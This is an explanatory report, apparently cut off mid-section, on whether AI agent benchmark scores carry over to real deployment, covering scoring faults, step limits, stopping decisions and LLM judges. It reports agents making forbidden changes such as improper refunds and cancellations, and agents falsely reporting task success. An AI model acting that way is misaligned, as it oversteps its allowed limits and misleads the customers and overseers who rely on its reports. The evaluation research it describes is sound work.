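# Whether constrained benchmark results transfer to open-ended deployment of AI agents

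## Benchmark episodes, deployments and the claims that link them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by looking up an order or cancelling a booking. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to compare agents. A benchmark episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the opening request until the benchmark's software scores it. Deployment is the use of an agent by real customers, whose requests, patience and number the tester does not control. A benchmark result transfers if it also holds in a specified deployment.

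Benchmark scores influence which agents firms release and buy, so it matters which results transfer to deployment. Financial advice is a demanding setting because mistakes are costly, customers often cannot see them, and regulators set rules for what an adviser may recommend.

### One episode, part by part

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks for an invented shop and an invented airline. In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent isn't told in advance what she wants. It has only the shop's policy document, a set of tools and whatever she types.

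The model inside the agent produces each message and each decision to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. The tools are small programs that read or change the shop's records. The shop has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the records.

Mei Davis is a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see. The simulator's wording varies between runs, but the facts in the script stay the same. Yao and colleagues tested each script on an agent and rewrote it until they were certain that only one outcome could be correct. The simulator can still make mistakes. For *τ²-Bench*, a successor to the same benchmark, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had annotators check conversations for them. The annotators found mistakes in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline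 ones, and in 12% and 13%, respectively, the mistake made the task impossible to complete.

An episode also needs a stopping rule. In τ-bench, an episode usually ends when the simulated customer sends a marker to show that it has finished. If the marker never comes, the harness ends the episode after 30 agent actions, counting both messages and tool calls. This is strictly a step limit, while other benchmarks use a turn limit, which caps the number of exchanges between agent and customer.

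The scorer then compares the final database with the one correct version, in which the shop has registered the return of the water bottle and nothing else has changed. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The episode passes only if both checks succeed. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may not be a real success, because an agent could still pass if it broke the shop's policy by registering the return without asking for the customer's explicit consent.

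All of these parts affect the score, including the ones that are supposed only to observe. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a scoring fault involving τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function finds the correct final state by running the reference solution in the same database that the agent used, and it never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, but Chen's harness scored each episode again after it had ended, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting the fault across 4,320 episodes cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and the differences were large enough to change which agent ranked first.

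### What a deployment leaves open

Few of these parts stay fixed once an agent is deployed. The firm replaces the model, edits the instructions and adds tools. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one such agent, recommends recalibrating the test set after any material change to models, prompts, tools or the system that runs them. A deployed agent's tools also act on live accounts, and no one resets the database between customers.

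In deployment, real customers may not know which facts matter, or may want two things that cannot both happen, and no researcher has checked beforehand that exactly one outcome is right. Simulated customers tend to be easier to serve. In financial advice, the correct answer depends on suitability, the requirement that advice fit the client's aims, willingness to take risk and ability to bear losses, and clients rarely volunteer all of that information.

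In deployment, there is no 30-action cap, or the firm sets its own limit to control costs. Conversations end when the customer leaves, the agent hands over to a human, or the software times out. A customer who leaves without saying anything may have got what she wanted or given up.

The scorer is the hardest part to replace, because a live service has no list of correct final states. Firms often ask another language model to read the transcript and judge it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the benchmark's own scoring on 2,160 episodes from τ²-bench. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation was polite and smooth, and the judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes with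 this kind of forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, and a judge built on a stronger model passed 6.

Among the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to one of two live versions of a service. This probably helps explain why a benchmark score and a live result are rarely available for the same agent.

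### Four claims from one score

When an agent scores 80% on a benchmark, people may cite the score to show that the agent can do the task, that it sometimes fails, that it is better than another agent, or that it will succeed with 80% of customers. These claims need different evidence.

In measurement theory, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and a result has external validity if it also holds outside the setting that produced it.

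The claim that an agent can do a task depends mostly on construct validity. Unlike a person's height, a capability can't be measured directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Researchers have to infer it from tests, and a pass supports the inference only if passing requires the ability in question. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an "agent" that returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks request things the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity. A score therefore needs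 support from transcripts, or at least from a comparison with a do-nothing agent. With that support, even a few genuine successes show that the agent can do the task under the test's conditions.

One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure happens at least sometimes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that, for safety purposes, a small number of incidents may be all an evaluator needs. The finding transfers to a deployment if whatever triggered the failure can also occur there. A clean record is much weaker evidence that an agent won't fail, because an agent that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure. A confirmed failure also doesn't show how often the failure happens, and the rate can vary widely between tasks. In Im's episodes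 without added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes 11.1% of the time, but that average combines 19.3% in the airline tasks with 0.8% in the shop tasks.

A claim that agent A is better than agent B requires evidence that the gap is larger than chance would produce and that the order stays the same when the tasks change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six varied benchmarks in which the correlation between any two rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Early in that study, with seven models, those that did well on one of the benchmarks seemed to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models there was almost no correlation (+0.02).

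Agents can also perform equally well on a benchmark but differ in ways that customers would soon notice. Kirgis and colleagues examined airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally reliable on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade in these tasks.

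The claim about 80% of customers is the hardest to support. A scoring error that affects two agents equally doesn't change their ranking, but it does change both of their success rates. A success rate is also an average over customers, so it can change with the mix of customers even if the agent stays the same.

### How the mix of customers changes the rate

The arithmetic is simple. Divide the customers into types. Then

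overall success = sum over types of (share of customers of that type × success rate with that type).

Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of customers who state everything it needs to know and 40% of customers who are vague. If 80% of the customers in a benchmark state everything and 20% are vague, the agent scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If the shares in deployment are 30% and 70%, its success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The drop comes entirely from the different mix of customers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) states the general rule that the success rate in a population is the average of the success rates on individual tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up.

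A different mix of customers can also reverse a ranking. Below, A is the agent from the example, and B is an invented agent that does worse than A with clear customers and better with vague ones.

| Agent | States everything | Vague | Benchmark mix (80/20) | Deployment mix (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 66% |

Rankings are still more stable than rates. If A did better than B with both types, A would rank higher under any mix of the two, even though its own rate would change with the mix.

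A firm that knows its mix of customers can adjust the benchmark result by putting its own shares into the formula. This reweighting works only if the success rate for each type of customer is the same in deployment as in the test, in which case agent A's overall rate must be between 40% and 90%. But suppose live customers who seem to state everything get some details wrong, and vague ones lose patience before the agent has asked its questions. If A's success rate falls to 70% with the clear customers and 25% with the vague ones, its overall rate is 38.5%, which is lower than any reweighting could have predicted. Reweighting also fails for a type of customer that the benchmark left out, because there is no success rate to weight.

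Success rates can change within a type of task. Barres and colleagues tested agents on the same types of phone fault in two setups. In one, the agent had a written summary of the problem and could operate everything itself, including the customer's phone. In the other, it had to guide a simulated customer through the steps that needed to be done on the customer's phone. Having to guide the customer lowered success by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. A firm that sorted its customers by type of fault would therefore have carried over the wrong success rates from one setup to the other.

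The same researchers described some simulated customers as comfortable with phones and others as easily flustered, and gave the rest no description. The agents tended to do better with the comfortable customers than with the flustered ones. Surprisingly, customers with no description were about as hard to serve as the flustered ones, or harder. Omitting the description does not produce a typical customer, and it is unclear which real people such a simulation represents.

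### Repeated attempts

An average also hides whether an agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose: the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Take 3 successes in 4 attempts, with k = 2. Four attempts make six possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 instead. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut runs too high on average.

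In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task, was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which is useful for a firm to know before it decides which tasks to assign to the agent.

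Flawed tasks also lower pass^k, because an agent that behaves correctly will fail them repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The pass^k metric does not capture variety among customers, because each attempt repeats the same script with the same facts and only the wording changes. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with 20 tasks, 20 attempts at each, and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error, the usual measure of how far chance may have shifted an estimate, of 2.5 points. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to 7.3 points. A thousand attempts at each task would measure the success rates on those 20 almost exactly, but the firm would learn nothing more about customers with other problems.

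## The same tasks under longer turn, step and time limits

Researchers can measure how much a turn, step or time limit affects an agent's results by changing only that limit and keeping the model, tasks, tools and scoring the same. Repeating a task many times under one limit doesn't show how the agent would do under another, such as the one a firm sets for its live service.

### Scores at different limits

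In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. In one task, an old page shows an expense claim of 850.00 euros, but a scan of the receipt, taken four minutes later, shows the correct total of 725.46 euros. The agent has to open the scan and act on the correct figure, and it passes only if it satisfies every required check. The reference solutions average about 10 steps and never take more than 18. Lai and colleagues told most of the agents that they had a limit of 20 steps. They then tested six models with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps.

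A capped run is one that hits a limit before the agent or the user ends it. All figures below are percentages of the 600 tasks.

| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 30 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Capped at 20 | Capped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 40.7 | 2.5 |
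| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8 | 19.0 | 29.2 | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 89.2 | 44.0 |

Doubling the limit raised Claude Opus 5's score by only 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 3% to 13% and still ran out of steps in 44% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most. Lai and colleagues also tested it with 60 steps, and it passed 30.7% of the tasks and ran out of steps in only 3.3%.

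The step limit also changed which model scored higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7.5 points with 20 steps and by 7.0 points with 30. With 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 2.0 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Lai and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.8 Flash at 60 steps with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 40, and Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 3.5 points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A firm that chose between the two models on their 20-step scores would have picked the better one for a service that allows 30 steps, but probably the weaker one for a service that allows 60.

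The main ranking in CLASHarness compares models run under different step limits. GPT-6 Astra comes first with 28.7% at a limit of 40 steps, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 25.2% at a limit of 20. At 40 steps each, the gap falls from 3.5 points to 1.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than both. Half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took 27 steps or more, so a 20-step limit would have cut most of its runs short unless it had used fewer steps.

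The effect of more reasoning can also depend on the step limit. Developers can set many models to reason more or less before acting. With a limit of 20 steps, Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks on its low setting and 3.0% on its high setting, and they concluded that long reasoning and repeated tool calls were using up the steps. With 40 steps, the high setting passed 13.0%. The low setting might also have improved with 40 steps, since it ran out of steps in 38.7% of the tasks at 20. More reasoning therefore hurt this model under a 20-step limit, but it is unclear whether it would under a looser one.

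Longer limits also raised scores in *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where agents arrange or build 3D scenes to match pictures and videos. Agents receive partial credit out of 100, so a run that hits the limit still gets credit for its unfinished scene. Raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps increased the overall scores of the eleven model configurations by 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed their ranking. Scores for finding the position of a camera rose by 51.3 points on average, whereas scores for reproducing the movement of doors, drawers and similar parts changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points.

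Gains can also level off early. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 102 research exercises, each a series of questions that require finding scientific papers and combining evidence from their figures and tables. An exercise counts as a success only if every answer is right. Success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls, but hardly rose from 10 to 15. Failures caused by running out of steps fell sharply with the first increase and only slightly with the second. Dong and colleagues infer that beyond a moderate limit, agents fail because they mishandle the evidence, which extra calls don't fix.

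This plateau may partly reflect another restriction in EpiBench. In exercises that require agents to reuse earlier evidence, the agent has no tools on the last question and must answer from what it has already collected. A higher limit on tool calls can help there only by letting the agent collect more beforehand. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success improved substantially. A flat curve therefore shows that raising one limit no longer helps while the other restrictions stay in place, and the agent may still be capable of more.

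### Why a capped run is not a failure

When a limit ends a run, no one learns what the agent would have done next. Statisticians call such an observation censored. For example, if a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know that those patients survived at least until the end of the study, but not how long they lived. Most benchmarks score a run that reaches the limit as a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit.

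Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds in 50, fails in 20 and reaches the limit in 30. If none of the 30 capped runs would have succeeded, its success rate without the limit is 50%. If all of them would have, it is 80%. More generally, if q is the share of capped runs that would have succeeded, then

success rate = (50 + 30q) / 100,

and the runs themselves reveal only that q is between 0 and 1. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much. A thousand runs with the same proportions would reduce the effect of chance on the two ends of the range, but the range would still be 50% to 80%.

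Narrowing the range requires an assumption about q. Analysts often leave out the capped runs, which gives 50 successes in 70 runs, or 71%. This assumes that capped runs would have succeeded as often as the others. A more cautious analyst might assume only that they would have succeeded no more often than the others, which gives a range of 50% to 71%. That is reasonable if runs are long because the task is hard or the agent is stuck, but not if the agent is slow and thorough. The best option is to estimate q directly, for example by picking 10 of the 30 capped tasks at random and repeating them with a much higher limit. If 4 succeeded, q would be roughly 0.4 and the estimated success rate 62%, although an estimate from ten runs would be very uncertain.

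The longer runs in CLASHarness provide a check on these assumptions. The ranges below assume that no run stopped by the 20-step cap had already passed, which fits the counts that Lai and colleagues report.

| Model | Range from the 20-step runs | Estimate without capped runs | Score at the highest limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2–25.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% (40 steps) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8–24.2% | 21.6% | 21.3% (40 steps) |
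| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3–61.0% | 34.3% | 27.2% (40 steps) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5–43.2% | 24.6% | 25.0% (40 steps) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8–79.7% | 38.7% | 30.7% (60 steps) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0–92.2% | 27.7% | 13.0% (40 steps, 44% still capped) |

Counting runs that hit the 20-step cap as failures would have underestimated Gemini 3.8 Flash's score under the longer limit by 18 points. Excluding those runs would have overestimated its score by 8 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by about 7, but would have been almost exactly right for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither method is reliable, and the 20-step results alone don't indicate which one will work for a particular model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the 20-step results provide almost no information about what the model can do with more steps.

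A capped run really is a failure if a firm plans to impose the same limit on its live agent, because customers whose tasks reach that limit won't get a result. In that case, the lower figure is the right one. The outcome is unknown only when the question is how the agent would do with a different limit.

### Cutting runs short and running them again

Zhao and colleagues got scores at several limits by evaluating saved stages of runs afterwards, so their result for 10 steps shows the state of the scene at that point in a run that could continue. Lai and colleagues started new runs under each limit, which can give different scores.

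Cutting recorded runs short requires no new runs, and it removes one source of chance, since the scores at every limit come from the same runs. But it can't show what would have happened after the last recorded step. It also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the shorter limit. The prompts that Zhao and colleagues print for the camera and layout tasks don't mention a step limit. An agent that knew it had only 10 steps might have settled on a rough camera position early and done better than it did in the shortened run.

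The step counts in CLASHarness indicate that agents adjust to the step limit. With a 20-step limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash used 17.8 steps on average. Its 244 capped runs used all 20, so the other 356 must have averaged about 16.3. If those 356 runs had stayed the same under the 30-step limit and the 244 capped runs had all used 30 steps, the average would have been 21.9. It was actually 23.4, so the agent must have taken more steps even on tasks it had previously finished within 20, most likely because it had information about the higher limit. The same arithmetic gives a similar result for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

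Because of this, a score from a new run under a higher limit can fall outside the range calculated from the old runs. Claude Opus 5, for example, ran out of steps in only 3 of the 600 tasks. Finishing those could have added at most 0.5 points, but its score rose by 1.8. The rest of the gain came from tasks that the old limit had not interrupted. Chance alone may explain it, because the standard error of the 20-step score is also 1.8 points. A researcher who saw only the two scores could wrongly attribute the improvement to the extra steps.

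A firm that wants to know how its agent will behave under a new limit will learn more from new runs than from shortened ones. Shortened runs are more useful for seeing how the work develops within a run, including whether it gets worse.

### What a short limit leaves out

So far, turn, step and time limits have mostly made agents look less able than they are. These limits can also make agents look better than they are, because some faults appear only in longer runs.

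One of these is looping. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to rebuild a scene with several moving objects. It made twelve tool errors and checked its work thirteen times, but by the limit of 80 steps it had not reproduced any of the moving objects. If the limit had been 20 steps, an observer might reasonably have guessed that the agent needed more time. Lai and colleagues found something similar with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Under the 40-step limit it kept rereading the same files and repeating commands, and its reasoning grew from about 8,800 tokens per task to about 23,200 (a token is a word or part of a word). The extra steps also let it pass 60 more tasks, so the lower limit had hidden some of its ability as well as a lot of wasted work.

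Agents can also undo good work. On the task of reproducing moving parts, one of the configurations that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 3.0 points lower at 150 steps than at 10. Both scores come from the same runs, so the later edits must have done more harm than good. When a task gives partial credit, an agent's score at the step limit can therefore be higher than its final score in a longer run. Similarly, if a financial advice agent recommended a suitable fund in its fifth message but switched to an unsuitable one in its fifteenth, after the client had asked about it again, a test limited to ten messages would record a success.

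A test with a short step limit can also overstate or understate costs. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cost per solved task fell from $4.44 with a 20-step limit to $3.50 with 40, because the agent solved many tasks that had previously cost money without being solved. It rose to $3.71 with 60 steps. A limit near 40 gave the lowest cost per solved task for this model and these tasks, which a test at only one limit could not have shown.

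Zhao and colleagues found that, across the eleven agent configurations, those that used more of their allowed steps tended to score lower (correlation −0.68). Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its allowance and GPT 5.4, on its medium reasoning setting, used 32.8%, but their overall scores were nearly the same (48.9 and 48.7). This is compatible with the gains from longer limits, because a slow agent may need its extra steps just to match a quick one.

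### Limits in a conversation with a customer

In all three benchmarks, the agent works without a live customer, so a higher limit requires only more money and computing time. In a conversation, the customer has to stay for the extra turns, so the number of turns is also limited by the customer's patience, which the firm doesn't control.

Suppose 100 people ask an agent where to invest their savings. Fifty receive a suitable recommendation, 20 receive an unsuitable one, and 30 leave before the agent recommends anything. If everyone had stayed, between 50% and 80% would have received a suitable recommendation. Leaving out the 30 is harder to justify than leaving out runs that hit a fixed step limit, which stops every run at the same point. People probably leave more often when the agent has misunderstood them or keeps asking questions they can't answer, so those who stay are likely to be easier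 to help. The firm can't repeat those conversations with a higher limit, but it can contact a sample of the people who left and find out what they needed.

Which models a limit stops also depends on whether it counts steps or minutes. In CLASHarness, Kimi K3 used 15.4 steps per task and took about 16 minutes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used 19.7 steps and took about 4 minutes. A 20-step limit mostly stops Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a ten-minute limit would mostly stop Kimi K3. Step limits aren't equivalent across harnesses either. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 with the same step limits in their own harness and in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and it scored 39.5 in one and 34.6 in the other. They point out that the two systems package actions differently, so the same limit may not allow the same amount of work.

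Anyone reporting a benchmark score should therefore state the limit, what it counts and whether the agent knew about it. They should also give the share of runs the limit ended, explain how the scorer treated those runs, and report scores for at least two limits. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of tasks with a 20-step limit, which ended 67% of its runs, and 30.7% with a 60-step limit, which ended 3%. If the highest limit still ends a large share of runs, as it does for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the report should give a range instead of a single success rate.

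## Agents that must decide for themselves when to stop

When a turn or step limit is generous or absent, the agent has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. It can stop too early, such as by recommending a fund before it learns that the client plans to buy a house next year. It can also stop too late and keep asking questions whose answers no longer matter. Benchmarks can test this judgment, but knowing about a limit can change when the agent stops.

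### Searching a source that has failed

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent gains nothing by continuing to search. Each question required combining two facts, which were in two of the ten paragraphs provided, and the agent had eight actions to search the paragraphs and answer. In one version, the source failed persistently: the software replaced every result with a paragraph from an unrelated question, so the agent could only answer from what it remembered from its training. In other versions, the source worked, failed partway through, or recovered after one to three bad results, so giving up at once was also a mistake.

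After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result had been useful. The models called the failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time but rarely acted on that judgment. Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only one of them. On the rest, it generally searched until its actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of actions on 282 of 284 such questions, even though it got 114 of them right when the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result.

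The agents may have lacked some information, such as how many actions they had. These are the main conditions Zhang and colleagues used to test this.

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| No cue | The prompt mentions neither the limit nor that an unanswered question counts as wrong |
| Permission | The agent may answer from its own knowledge |
| Stated budget | Permission, plus the limit, a countdown and a warning that no answer counts as wrong |
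| Stated rule | Permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row |
| Enforced rule | After five results in a row that the agent judged useless, the harness allows only an answer |

Permission to stop barely affected two of the three smallest models. It made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, but often too soon. When the source was going to recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B only partly followed the stated rule, and the other two open models answered early regardless of what they had judged.

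With a stated budget, the three smallest models answered more often, but mostly on their last action. The researchers then doubled the limit from 8 actions to 16. The table shows results for the persistently failing source, with the 8-action figure before the arrow and the 16-action figure after it.

| Model | Stated budget: median answering action | Stated budget: searches and lookups | Stated budget: correct | Enforced rule: median answering action |
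|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% | 2 → 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% | 6 → 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% | 6 → 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% | 6 → 6 |

The small models roughly doubled their searches but got no more answers right. Under the enforced rule, the stopping point stayed the same for every model, usually the sixth action, right after five useless results. However, Qwen2.5-7B often answered after one useless result without the rule forcing it to.

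The enforced rule isn't a general solution. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule made the agent give up just before the recovery, which cut success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Answers from memory can also be out of date. If an agent giving financial advice repeatedly fails to find current interest rates, it should probably hand over to a human instead of guessing.

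### Why equal success rates can hide different reasons for stopping

Across all six versions of the source, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 46.4% of questions with a stated budget and 47.4% under the enforced rule, a difference easily explained by chance. With the stated budget, the model mostly waited for the deadline, whereas under the enforced rule its own judgments determined when it stopped. The scores are similar because searches are free in this test and an answer from memory is about as good at the eighth action as at the sixth. If searches cost money or the limit changed, the two agents would no longer perform equally well.

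The point at which an agent stops can also mislead. If a source fails from the start, each step adds another useless result, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action appears to be reacting to five failures. The measure Zhang and colleagues chose in advance had this flaw. It compared how often agents answered after four or five failures with how often they answered after one or two. A simulated agent that always answered at action six scored +0.50, higher than the +0.44 scored by one that actually counted useless results.

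They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ is the probability that the agent answers if it judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

An agent that stops based only on elapsed time scores zero, and one that stops in response to a run of useless results scores above zero. Qwen3-8B scored −0.20 with a stated budget and +0.33 under the enforced rule, which produces a positive score by design. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has a reason to stop and answer. A separate analysis accounted for this and still found that, without a cue, the small models were no more likely to stop after each further useless result.

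The evidence on larger models is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 failing-source questions without a cue, and when it stopped depended partly on the evidence. But without the enforced rule, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where that rule intervened. Its failure to act on its own judgment is therefore less severe, but still common. The finding that agents wait for the deadline is less certain. Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit only for the four open models, and the largest model's stopping point shifted by only one action. When they told Claude Haiku 4.5 its limit and penalized each search, it answered almost every failing-source question, typically on the seventh of eight actions, with no clear link to the evidence. They did not test whether it would have waited longer with a limit of 16.

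Agents can also search for too long even when the source works. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions that required combining four facts and made it keep notes on what was confirmed and what was still open. The agent ran out of its 20 turns on 24.7% of questions, often after finding enough to answer. A message at turn 14 telling it to answer from its notes cut that share to 11.1% and raised correct answers from 49.1% to 53.1%. Sending the message at turn 6 nearly eliminated unanswered questions, but correct answers fell to 48.1% because the agent often had too little evidence by then.

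### Reaching a goal and reporting it

An agent that acts for a customer also has to recognise when it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated houses. The agent sees pictures from its own viewpoint and carries out tasks such as turning on a lamp, but it is not told whether an action worked. To pass, it must get the house into the right state and then send a report that matches that state. The researchers also scored whether the house was in the right state, regardless of the report.

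| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 passed more than twice as many episodes. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

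An agent with a small gap can still give unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Their gaps are small partly because they reached the goal so rarely that there were few successes to misreport. When an agent falsely claimed success, it had usually made no progress. In banking, an agent that doesn't realise a transfer has gone through might send it again, while one that wrongly reports success leaves the customer with an unpaid bill.

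Poor navigation doesn't fully explain the failures. When Chen and colleagues told agents whether something was out of reach or blocking their path, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 points more often, and its pass rate rose almost as much. GPT-5.4 reached the goal 4.5 points more often, but its pass rate rose only 2.3 points. These results include models from leading laboratories, though newer ones have since replaced them. The size of the gaps may also be specific to agents that work from pictures and get no confirmation. A bank's software, for example, usually confirms a transfer.

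### Learning when to stop asking

Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to stop, but it can also teach the agent to rely on the wrong cue. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a simulated patient enough questions. They looked for conversations that had reached a good place to stop because the last answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then made a second version of each conversation, replacing the last question with one that left that chance below 30%. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the model had to learn which information mattered. The training examples also included written reasons for stopping or continuing.

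A comparison model trained on ordinary conversations mostly learned to stop when the conversation got long, regardless of what the patient had said. On a separate set of skin-disease cases, it did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions. The CaRT model still did better than the fixed rule, though by less than on cases like those in its training. When shown conversations from such pairs, it made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model and 50% for guessing. A version trained without the written reasons reached 85%, but Liu and colleagues suspect it had adapted too closely to this kind of example. The CaRT model had only 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a frontier model would gain from the same training.

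An agent's repeated runs can agree even when its answer is wrong, so agreement may not be a safe signal to stop. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal activity at the fourth step. When that activity was similar across runs, the runs also tended to have similar lengths, largely because the model had read the same documents. But the similarity was about as high for questions the model consistently got wrong (0.93 out of 1) as for those it got right (0.90). Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its behaviour steadier than a neutral message of the same length did, but didn't make it more accurate.

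Some of the answers consistently marked wrong may have been right. Under the original scoring, the model failed all ten attempts on 23 questions, so its accuracy could be at most 77%. In the later experiment with prompts, Mehta and Datta scored answers more leniently, and the standard agent's accuracy was 92.3%. The comparison between right and wrong answers is therefore weaker than it looks, and it comes from an older open model. In practice, three runs that recommend the same fund may still all have misread the client in the same way.

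### What a question is worth

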